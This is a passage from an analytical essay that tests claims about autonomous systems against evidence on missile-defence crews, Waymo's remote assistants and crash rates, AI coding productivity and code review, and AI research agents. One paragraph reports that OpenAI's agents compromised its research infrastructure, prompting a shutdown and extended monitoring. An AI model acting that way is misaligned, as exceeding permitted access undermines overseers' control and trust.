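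Expert crews would probably have had a better chance than novices of saving the two aircraft, but a crew that is readier to doubt the machine will sometimes doubt it wrongly. If experts had stopped half of the mistaken engagements and, by hesitating, spoiled one in twenty of the correct ones, they would on average have saved one aircraft and let through 0.45 missiles over the 11 engagements. If they had spoiled a quarter of the correct ones, they would have let through more than two missiles for each aircraft saved. Hoffman and colleagues have no data on this trade-off, so their case for expertise is plausible but incomplete. They also weren't neutral, since Hawley worked at the laboratory that investigated the incidents, and Hoffman and Bradshaw had helped write the list of myths.

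### What a robotaxi's remote assistants do

Driverless taxis are a harder test of Bradshaw and colleagues' argument, because they work in busy cities with nobody behind the wheel. Their operators still keep people in distant offices who can help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles how this remote help works.

The companies distinguish firmly between remote driving and remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. An assistant might explain an unusual road closure, but can't steer or brake. If a truck gets no response, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

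Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, has a similar arrangement. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants don't continuously watch any vehicle. In an ambiguous situation, the car sends a question to a shared pool of assistants. One of them answers, and the car can use or reject the advice. Waymo's letter to the senator adds that the tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and that an exchange typically takes seconds. The car keeps driving while it waits, and usually resolves the question before the assistant replies.

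A specialist Waymo team in the United States deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. It can also tell a car that has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road to creep out of the lane at 2 mph, though as of February Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla gives its operators more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

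The senator's staff argue that a car that pulls over when it loses contact is relying on people. The companies answer that it can stop safely without them. They can both be right, because a stopped car may be safe without having finished its trip. Even by the companies' account, then, people still make up for a shortcoming in the machines, although it affects whether a trip finishes more than whether it is safe.

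The distinction between advice and control is also less clear than the companies suggest. All seven assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The assistant couldn't steer the car, but the wrong answer still affected where it went. Having a human available therefore isn't a benefit in itself. The assistant has to see enough of the scene to answer correctly, and the car has to be able to detect a bad answer.

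Every company refused to tell the senator how often assistants step in, the figure that would best test the claim about shortcomings. Waymo wrote that improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile but gave no number. It argued that a raw count would mislead because most requests need no answer. That is a sensible objection to publishing only the raw count, but Waymo could publish how many requests people answered and what share of those answers changed the car's plan.

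### How many people per car

According to its published figures, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The ratio on the road is lower because some vehicles are always charging or parked, but Waymo keeps the exact figure confidential.

The same figures give an upper limit on how much help each trip gets. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid trips a week, so each hour of assistance covered about 34 trips. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could have spent only about 1.8 minutes on the average trip. That is too little time for someone in an office to be secretly driving each car, but it would allow frequent short questions, such as ten exchanges of ten seconds each.

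Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* mistook 70, the number of assistants on duty at any one time, for the number Waymo employs. Keeping 70 people on duty all week takes 70 × 168/40, or about 294, employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. With 3,000 cars, that is one employed assistant for about every ten cars.

Most of the people who keep the cars running aren't assistants. Jalopnik reported that the fleet has more than 3,800 vehicles and each depot has about 70 workers. One worker described parking and charging the cars, collecting their data, fixing technical faults and passing dirty cars on to cleaners. If Waymo had one such depot in each of the 14 cities to which Jalopnik says it has expanded, it would have 980 depot workers, or about one for every four cars. The real number could be higher, because the San Francisco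 area has several depots, or lower if some cities have small ones. Waymo told the senator that it has few assistants compared with its test drivers, mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards, though a company has an obvious reason to mention local jobs to a politician.

Conventional taxis also need mechanics and cleaners, so the fair comparison is the total hours of human work per trip, which Waymo hasn't published for any year. The visible change is that each car no longer needs someone ready to drive it, which used to be the largest human job in the business.

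Some of the work that remains for people looks like coordination, which better driving wouldn't remove. In *Are robotaxis finally here?*, the journalist Domonoske (2026) recalled ordering a Waymo in Los Angeles that caused trouble for construction workers trying to get a large truck through a junction. A human driver would probably have understood a wave of the hand. The software's shortcoming here was in working with other people, which supports the view that a machine in a crowded street has to be able to cooperate. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that as Waymo expands, its cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared to handle.

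### Crashes without a driver

Taking the driver out would prove little if the cars crashed more. The evidence so far suggests that Waymo's crash less.

A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without anyone in the driving seat. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's own researchers produced the 2025 study, so an outside check is valuable.

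The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US research group, has now made one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that US regulators require from companies with automated vehicles. They first had to account for differences in reporting, because the companies report almost any contact, while people often don't tell the police even about crashes that injure someone. A direct comparison would therefore make the automated cars look far more dangerous than they are.

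The researchers began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that weren't really crashes, didn't happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving, along with two that lacked a usable description. They read the description of each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had been an ordinary one. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%.

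Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so crash rates could be calculated only for Waymo. Its driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The study is a preprint that hasn't yet passed peer review, and the judgement about calling the police is subjective. But Waymo's rate was 32% of the human rate, so the true number of Waymo crashes would have to be about three times the judges' count for the two rates to be equal.

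A fairer objection is to the comparison group. Domonoske reports that many safety experts would rather compare the cars with professional drivers, or at least with people who are sober and paying attention. The institute's president made a similar point in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), listing impairment, drowsiness and lapses of attention among the reasons that people do worse. He also limited his conclusion to driving "on a limited scale". The cars in the study didn't use motorways, for example.

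Waymo's newer figures are even better, but nobody has reviewed them. EVwire repeats the company's claim that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over 220 million miles to March 2026, a difference of 45 crashes. Those numbers imply about 48 crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo, so two or three more Waymo crashes would noticeably change the percentage.

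This record covers the whole work system, so it can't show how safe the cars would be without remote assistance. The federal data can't show this either. Teoh and colleagues found that every driverless crash coded as having a remote operator or assistant involved Cruise, a Waymo rival owned by General Motors, and every crash coded as having none involved Waymo, even though Waymo has remote assistants. The category also combines remote assistance with remote driving. A company could answer the question by withholding assistance on a random sample of low-risk trips and comparing delays, stranded cars and crashes with those on ordinary trips.

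The rear-end figures are relevant to the claim that joint work is part of the mission. Other drivers still rear-end Waymo's cars at 60% of the rate at which they rear-end human-driven cars. Even a car that never made a mistake would sometimes be rear-ended, and somebody or something would then have to calm the passenger, talk to the police and exchange details with the other driver.

A car's actions after an impact can greatly affect the outcome, as Cruise's experience shows. Teoh and colleagues recount that in October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. Although the other vehicle caused the first impact, the dragging was a failure of the Cruise car. Pulling over is usually the safe response for a driverless car in trouble, but it is dangerous when someone is trapped underneath.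 A person at the scene would know to keep the car still, while a remote assistant would have to find out what had happened before the car moved.

According to Teoh and colleagues, this collision and the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test vehicle were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. They caution that such cases may not be typical, and two events can't establish a crash rate. But the consequences support the view that people remain responsible for a machine that no one is driving.

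### OpenAI's "research intern"

An AI agent that does research might need people less, since it has no passengers or police to deal with. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes human direction, building one doesn't count against either claim about the fifth myth.

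OpenAI also measured how often people intervened in agents' work. It used an AI classifier to review tasks whose outcome it could establish, and sorted them by how long they would have taken a person. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI concludes that agents still require significant steering, especially on complex work.

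News coverage has described these tasks as needing intervention, but the count shows only that researchers intervened. A researcher may interrupt an agent because it is about to fail, because she has changed her mind, or because she is impatient. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and complete 60, 27 without help and 33 after an intervention. If no intervention caused a failure, the agents would have completed between 27 and 60 tasks on their own, and these figures can't give a narrower range. To estimate the number, OpenAI could leave the agents alone on a random selection of tasks and compare the success rates.

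The number of people per machine has fallen. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its staff worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, or about a third of a person per agent. But a researcher can set four agents to work on the same problem and throw away three of the results, so more running time per person doesn't mean that each agent needs proportionally less help. OpenAI cautions that overall research progress probably won't grow as fast as measures like these.

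People also still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy or pause a system. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write. This could be because the mission itself requires joint work, or because of another shortcoming that better models will remove. OpenAI's next goal may help show which. It plans an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If such a system chose questions as fruitful as those its human colleagues chose, the lack of planning by today's agents would look like a shortcoming. OpenAI says that the system would still work under human supervision, and that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement should depend on democratic choices, which people would keep making because they want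 to, even if the machine could decide.

Events at OpenAI in July also suggest that people do more than make up for what machines can't do. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used to train them and brought it back with more restrictions. It also paused some training for two weeks and extended its monitoring. The agents caused this extra work by doing something that weaker ones probably couldn't have done. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. If that is right, some jobs could need more people per machine as the machines get better at them.

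## Whether machines replace human work or change it

OpenAI's agents created new work for its staff, who had to shut down, restrict and monitor them. People who believe the sixth myth leave side effects like this out of their plans. They expect a machine to simply replace a person, or multiply what a person can do, while everything around it stays the same.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that help of any kind changes the task. Someone who writes an essay on a computer instead of with a pencil usually finishes sooner, but she depends on electricity and needs different skills. Someone who buys a household robot stops doing the chore and starts setting goals for the robot and checking its progress. They conclude that more autonomous machines need different human expertise and "not always fewer humans".

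Automatic lifts come close to being a counterexample to the claim that machines change human work rather than replace it. They replaced lift attendants and left passengers only the tiny job of pressing a button. Since even lifts changed the surrounding work slightly, it isn't very informative to learn that a machine did so. The important questions are how much the work changed and whether the new work used up the time the machine saved.

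### From dividing tasks to the substitution myth

In early function allocation, people did the tasks that needed sophisticated judgement, and machines did those that needed extremely precise movement. For tasks that either could do, researchers later proposed software that would assign each one to whichever was free.

Bradshaw and colleagues object that people and machines share many functions, and that automating part of a job creates new ways for them to depend on each other. This can go wrong when designers overlook part of the job. For example, a pharmacist who counts pills by hand also notices when a dose looks strange. If the pharmacy buys a counting machine, the machine counts better than she did, but nobody looks at the pills any more, because noticing strange doses was never on the designers' list of tasks to allocate.

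In a 2002 chapter that the 2013 article cites, Christoffersen and Woods criticised the substitution myth, the assumption that designers can swap machine activity for human activity "without otherwise affecting the operation of the system". In the same year, Dekker and Woods published *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title mocks lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argued that a machine's strength does more than offset a human weakness, because working with the machine gives people new strengths and weaknesses. Woods co-wrote both works and the 2013 article, so the three represent a single line of argument.

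The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made an important part of the case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She described designers who automate most of a job and leave the operator with whatever they can't automate. The operator spends the day monitoring, which is tiring, and rarely practises the skills that an emergency requires. An operator who used to control a plant by hand for 1,000 hours a year and now does so for 1% of that time gets 10 hours of practice, probably at the worst moments. Bainbridge concluded that automating a plant increases the training its operators need, a lesson the US Army missed with its Patriot crews.

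Her argument assumes that the machine hands the hard cases to its operators. It is much weaker if the machine gets better at emergencies too, or if operators can practise in a good simulator. But it explains why automating 99% of a job may not reduce the need for skill by the same amount.

The Defense Science Board accepted the criticism but kept function allocation. Right after warning about the "Substitution Myth", it told planners that the proper approach was to decide how to allocate cognitive functions between the person and the computer. This resembles the old method, but the Board's three questions for designers make it more careful, and it allows people and computers to share a function. Some allocation is unavoidable, since a person or a computer has to land the aircraft. The mistake is to only allocate functions, as the pharmacy did. Some designers now start instead from how people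 and machines depend on each other.

### Eight promises about automation

Bradshaw and colleagues back up their criticism with the table they took from Sarter, Woods and Billings, whose 1997 chapter was largely about aviation. In simplified form, it reads:

| Promised benefit | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| The machine does a person's task, and performance improves. | People's roles and habits change. |
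| It takes work off people. | It creates new mental work, and people have to do more, or do it faster. |
| It focuses attention on the right answer. | People have more to keep track of. |
| People need to know less. | They need new skills, and may lack the context to make decisions. |
| The machine works on its own. | Success depends on how well it works with others. |
| People need the same feedback as before. | Their new roles require new kinds of feedback. |
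| The machine makes the work more flexible. | Extra features and modes create new kinds of error. |
| People make fewer errors. | New errors come from poor coordination, and machines can hide information that people need. |

The right-hand column is supposed to be "actual experience", but some entries are closer to principles. For example, the entry saying that success depends on teamwork is a claim about what matters, and no accident report could establish it alone. The table also leaves out every case in which a promise came true, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how often to expect the bad outcome.

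Many of the entries describe a pilot's situation well. For example, a crew that has lost track of which mode a cockpit computer is in can easily be surprised by what it does. But a cockpit is an unusual workplace, with a small, highly trained crew who can't fly two aircraft at once even with a better autopilot. In an office, a tool that makes someone twice as fast can lead a manager to ask for twice as much work, so the entry about people having to do more needs evidence from other workplaces.

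### The law of stretched systems

That entry refers to what Woods and Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, which holds that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", so people use each improvement to work faster or do more. A hospital that buys a faster scanner books more patients, and the staff who run it stay as busy as before.

The Defense Science Board gives the example of drone patrols, each of which keeps an aircraft over an area. Planners had expected about 20 patrols for reconnaissance and finding targets, but demand grew to 85, around the clock and with a broader mission. It became common for 170 people to support a single patrol. At that rate, 20 patrols would need 3,400 people and 85 would need 14,450.

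The law could explain why commanders wanted so many patrols. Troops found it extremely useful to see over the next hill, and aircraft that could watch a road for hours helped them find hidden bombs. But the law doesn't explain why each patrol needed 170 people. According to the Board, the services rushed prototypes to war. The designers had built them for remote control and given little thought to what software could do instead of people. Troops then used the aircraft in unexpected ways, and the services added staff to work around the limitations. On this account, much of the staffing came from too little autonomy, so it's a poor example of autonomy failing to save labour.

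The intelligence analysts are a better example of an improved machine creating more human work. They and others who process sensor data made up about a third of the staff. The Predator drone collected more data, so the services needed 30% more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. However, the country was at war, and commanders might have asked for far more patrols whatever the aircraft could do.

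### What could refute the law

The law is hard to refute as stated. If demand rises after an improvement, that confirms the law, and if it doesn't, a defender can say that demand hasn't caught up yet. Mass redundancies don't refute it either, because a company that buys a better tool and dismisses half its staff is still running at capacity if the remaining half are fully busy.

Bradshaw and colleagues draw a more testable conclusion, which is that more efficient technology doesn't reduce human workload accordingly. One can measure this as the share of the saved time that extra work absorbs:

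share absorbed = (A − S) / (B − S)

B is the hours people worked before the improvement, S is the hours they would need to produce the same output with the new tool, and A is the hours they actually work afterwards. If a team worked 1,000 hours a month, could now do the same work in 500, and works 900, the team has absorbed 80% of the saving. A share of 1 means the tool saved no hours overall, and a share above 1 means people work more than before.

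The claim would be weakened if organisations free to ask for more absorbed almost none of the saving over a period fixed in advance. Machinery greatly reduced the number of farm workers in rich countries, partly because people can eat only so much. So a universal law about workload is false, at least if the "system" is an industry. It is more useful to ask which kinds of work have enough unmet demand to absorb most of the saving.

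### A company that asked for twice as much

Software is a good candidate, since most companies have a long list of features they would like to build. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to a program, usually for a colleague to review first.

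The target fits the law well, because the company responded to a better tool by asking for more output instead of shortening hours. But the researchers were looking for a company with such a target, so we can't tell from this case how common such targets are.

Pull requests per active developer rose slowly, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase, since other things changed at the company in the same months. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46 (e^0.38) at the level of use in April 2026.

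Even that figure is uncertain. Most of the estimated effect comes from a link between output and accumulated use, and productive developers may use AI more because they have more to do. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who hadn't started yet, give average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. It seems fairly safe to say that AI raised output, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

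The developers' workload didn't fall. They were active on 15.2 days a month after adopting AI, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Both figures probably overstate the change, because they come from timestamps and every extra pull request adds one. Still, if active days are even a rough guide to hours, the developers used all the time they saved for more work. The company's monthly spending on one of the AI tools, Claude Code, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

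The kind of work changed too. Managers gained the most, with about 86% more pull requests, compared with 27% to 42% for engineers, depending on grade. He et al. suggest that AI let managers who had shipped little code contribute more. A manager who returns to programming is doing a different job, which the idea of a multiplier doesn't capture.

### The reviewers

The biggest change was in code review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Applying the percentages that He and colleagues report gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests as they grew to 310:

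| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with written comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Reviews with comments rose by two-thirds, but only by about 11% per reviewer. Most of the other human reviews were approvals without comments, which don't show whether the reviewer read every line or barely looked.

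AI reviewers filled much of the gap. They covered about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. This is the best evidence in the study for simple substitution, because a machine took over part of a human job without obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers accounted for developers' workload.

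These measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and they would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain. They would also miss the software equivalent of the pharmacist's glance at the pills. Developers review each other's code to catch mistakes and to learn how the program works. If an AI reviewer catches the mistakes, the company may not notice for years that fewer of its people understand the program.

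At this company, a pull request marked as AI-written was about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same person in the same month. The reviews seem to have become thinner because reviewers were short of time for everything, not because of AI-written code in particular. AI-written changes that did get a human review took about 20% longer to go from first review to final merge, even after allowing for size.

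Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", a term that suggests people who run many agents at once. But people had reviewed only about half of this group's work in early 2024, before agents were in use. About 30 points of the group's 50-point gap therefore already existed, and agents could account for at most the other 20 or so.

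More worryingly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. About two-thirds of them came from people who didn't own any of the code they were changing, and project members approved these newcomers' changes faster than those of core developers. If reviewers were spending their time where mistakes were most likely, one would expect newcomers' changes to take longer to approve.

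### Why doubling output takes more than doubling speed

A simple example shows why review becomes a bottleneck. A developer has 30 hours a week for writing and reviewing code. Each change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, and everyone reviews as many changes as they write. She can therefore complete six changes a week, spending 24 hours writing and 6 reviewing.

If she has to complete 12 changes, reviewing takes 12 hours and leaves 18 for writing, or an hour and a half per change. AI has to make her write about 2.7 times as fast, not twice as fast. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. If review time grew in proportion, 12 reviews would take almost 21 hours. That would leave her about 45 minutes to write each change, so she would have to write more than five times as fast.

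Even if AI wrote everything instantly, she could review only about 17 of the larger changes in 30 hours, less than three times her original output. To go beyond that, the team has to review faster, skip some reviews or give them to a machine. The company let more changes skip human review and relied on AI reviewers instead, but it didn't get faster at reviewing. The reduction in human review helps explain how developers could double their output without writing code five times as fast.

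This also helps to explain why studies of AI coding disagree so much. He and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster, but most isolated tasks don't include a colleague's review. They also cite METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they could use AI. The trial tested early-2025 tools on mature projects, and at the company, too, the gain was small and not statistically significant in older code. METR's February 2026 update pointed towards a speedup with newer tools, but METR didn't consider the new data reliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

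### From code to finished software

A pull request is only a step towards software people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the process further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured commits, which are saved sets of changes, across three generations of AI tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with a developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

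The increase was smaller for finished software. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, developers with AI started 50% more projects than those without it but made only 30% more releases. Since they made 2.8 times as many commits, they made more than twice as many commits per release. Some of those commits may have improved the releases, which a count of releases wouldn't measure.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. (An elasticity of zero would mean that neither is any use without more of the other, and a very high one would mean that they are interchangeable.) One standard formula with this elasticity, giving AI and people equal weight, is

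Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, A is AI effort and H is human effort. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling only the AI effort raises it by just 21%. With unlimited AI and no extra human effort, output could never rise by more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights would produce a ceiling of this kind.

This is strong evidence against a simple multiplier, at least for the tools and working practices of the time, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is permanent. An elasticity estimated while people test, approve and release software may change once companies let agents do those jobs too, as the company with the AI reviewers had begun to do.

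Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. The usage result is weaker evidence about human bottlenecks in production, because people have limited time to spend on their phones and a good new app may just take users from an old one. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) similarly cautions that the data on rising public coding activity don't show how much more usable software resulted or whether agents caused the rise.

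The same paper looked at the special files in which programmers leave standing instructions for an agent. It found about 1.1 million called AGENTS.md on the public part of GitHub, and about 870,000 called CLAUDE.md. Developers didn't need these files before they had agents. Agents can write some of the files, but somebody still has to decide what the instructions should be. This is a small example of the new work that Bradshaw and colleagues predict.

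### Cases that look more like replacement

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is harder for them to explain. In July 2026, one engineer oversaw the port of 535,496 lines in 11 days. Reading that much code at 400 lines an hour would take 1,339 hours, and there are only 264 hours in 11 days. The engineer can't have reviewed it in the ordinary way, so the review bottleneck evidently didn't stop the project.

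A port suits machines unusually well, because the old program shows how the new one should behave. An engineer can run both and compare the results without reading every line. Few projects have such a complete reference, and someone building a new product must first work out what it should do. The engineer's job also changed from writing code to directing and checking a huge amount of it, as Bradshaw and colleagues would expect. But if one person can do in 11 days what would otherwise occupy a team for months, far more work disappeared than changed, and the work that disappeared would matter more to anyone deciding how many programmers to hire.

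Employment figures could show whether companies are making that decision. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They don't claim that AI is replacing workers in general, and the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

This relative gap could mean that the exposed group lost 19% of its jobs while employment among its peers stayed level, or that it lost none while employment among its peers grew by about 23%. The cause is also disputed, since higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic could have led technology companies to recruit fewer beginners even without AI. Still, the gap is concentrated among young workers, as one would expect if agents were taking over the simpler tasks that companies used to give beginners.

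That would be a fairly plain case of substitution, but it would also change the rest of the work. Beginners who write simple code are also learning to judge more difficult code. If companies stop hiring beginners, they will eventually have fewer experienced people to review what the agents produce. Bainbridge worried about operators who lose their skills through lack of practice, whereas these reviewers would never have acquired the skills.

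## Whether full autonomy is possible and desirable

The seventh myth is that engineers can, and always should, build machines whose work nobody has to review. A company that stopped training new reviewers would eventually need such machines. Bradshaw and colleagues reject both parts of the myth in two short paragraphs, which also discuss the law of stretched systems. They rely on the rest of their article to show that full autonomy isn't possible, and on the table of promised and actual effects of automation to show that it isn't always desirable. They argue least against this myth, although it is the most sweeping on their list.

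### What "full" has to cover

Bradshaw and colleagues call full autonomy "barely possible" in "the simplistic sense" of the term, but they don't define that sense. They probably mean competence in every task and situation. They argue elsewhere that nobody has such competence. If so, "barely possible" overstates the chance of achieving it, and no planner needs that kind of autonomy anyway.

In a narrower sense, full autonomy is common. *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) gives the example of a dishwasher, which its owner can forget about between closing the door and unloading the plates. The dishwasher does one whole job in conditions that its makers control almost completely.

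Driving is a harder case. Young and Stanton, who study human factors at the University of Southampton, thought it would probably be several decades before a machine could drive with no human to fall back on. Three years later, Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in places and conditions the company has chosen, and remote assistants help some of the taxis finish their trips by answering requests for help. Whether Young and Stanton were too pessimistic depends on whether those assistants count as a fallback.

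"Barely possible" understates the difficulty of building a fully autonomous machine that can do anything anywhere, but it is false for a dishwasher, which already does its one job without help. Planners argue about cases between these two, where the useful question is how wide a range of work one machine can handle alone. Bradshaw and colleagues made a prediction about this.

### The forecast about generality

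"The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" said that, for the foreseeable future, even the brightest machine agents would be "limited in the generality, if not the depth" of their abilities to reason, adapt, deal with people and sense the world. People make mistakes, but they reason in many ways and are sensitive to context, which lets an organisation adapt when something unexpected happens.

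The forecast is hard to test because it has no date or measure, and everything is limited to some extent. A fair reading is that a machine could excel at one kind of work but would stay poor at most others, while people could move between kinds of work. That described the machines of 2013 well, since a chess program, for example, couldn't book a flight.

It doesn't describe current language models. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra leads in software engineering, cybersecurity, science, web browsing and professional work, and reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. These are a company's claims about its own product, but even a model that only came close to leading in each field would have a range that no machine had in 2013.

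Unfamiliar tasks are a better test of general ability, because OpenAI may have trained the model for each of these fields, giving it many narrow skills and no general one. Buntz recounts that when the ARC Prize Foundation released its ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, the best frontier system it tested scored 0.50%. By September, Astra had reached 62.7% in the neutral harness, so the March scores were not proof of a basic limit. However, the games have fixed rules and a clear way to win, which most jobs lack.

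Researchers have also tried agents on longer and messier work. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to build a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run) that could compile the whole Linux kernel. In another trial, Claude had to run a small shop in an office. Such trials are better evidence of the range of tasks agents can do than of their reliability, because they involve few attempts and people often have to step in.

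The forecast has held up better for dealing with people. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) observed that computer vision at that time couldn't understand the social cues of pedestrians and cyclists. The Waymo that got in the way of construction workers in Los Angeles suggests the problem remains, though one anecdote can't show how common it is.

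### Two papers that agents couldn't write

Research is a good test of the ability to adapt, because researchers often find out halfway through that their original idea doesn't work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions whose answers weren't yet public. Each was the central question of a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the agent didn't see the paper. The researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agent's result as they would a conference submission.

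One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables of numbers has drifted beyond what the model can handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Even specialists had underestimated the agents. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question on this expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

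The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the problems began when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, and then argued that no good detector of this kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

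The agents also had plenty of warning. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, whereas a researcher with a rejected draft and money left would presumably have tried something else.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. It found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones, but its experiments were still too small and made no new contribution.

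These failures support the 2013 forecast's claim about adapting, but count against its claim that the weakness would be a lack of range. Bradshaw and colleagues expected machines to be very capable within a narrow range. These agents could handle nearly every stage of a research project, but did the most important one badly. They lacked the judgement to see that a line of work had failed and to start again.

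The evidence is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. They studied two papers, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the submissions. One member of the core team co-wrote the original paper on drifting data. The team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, says that colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute suggested the method and that the institute also supplied graders for the persona paper. Some team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team discloses this and has released the reviews so that others can check them.

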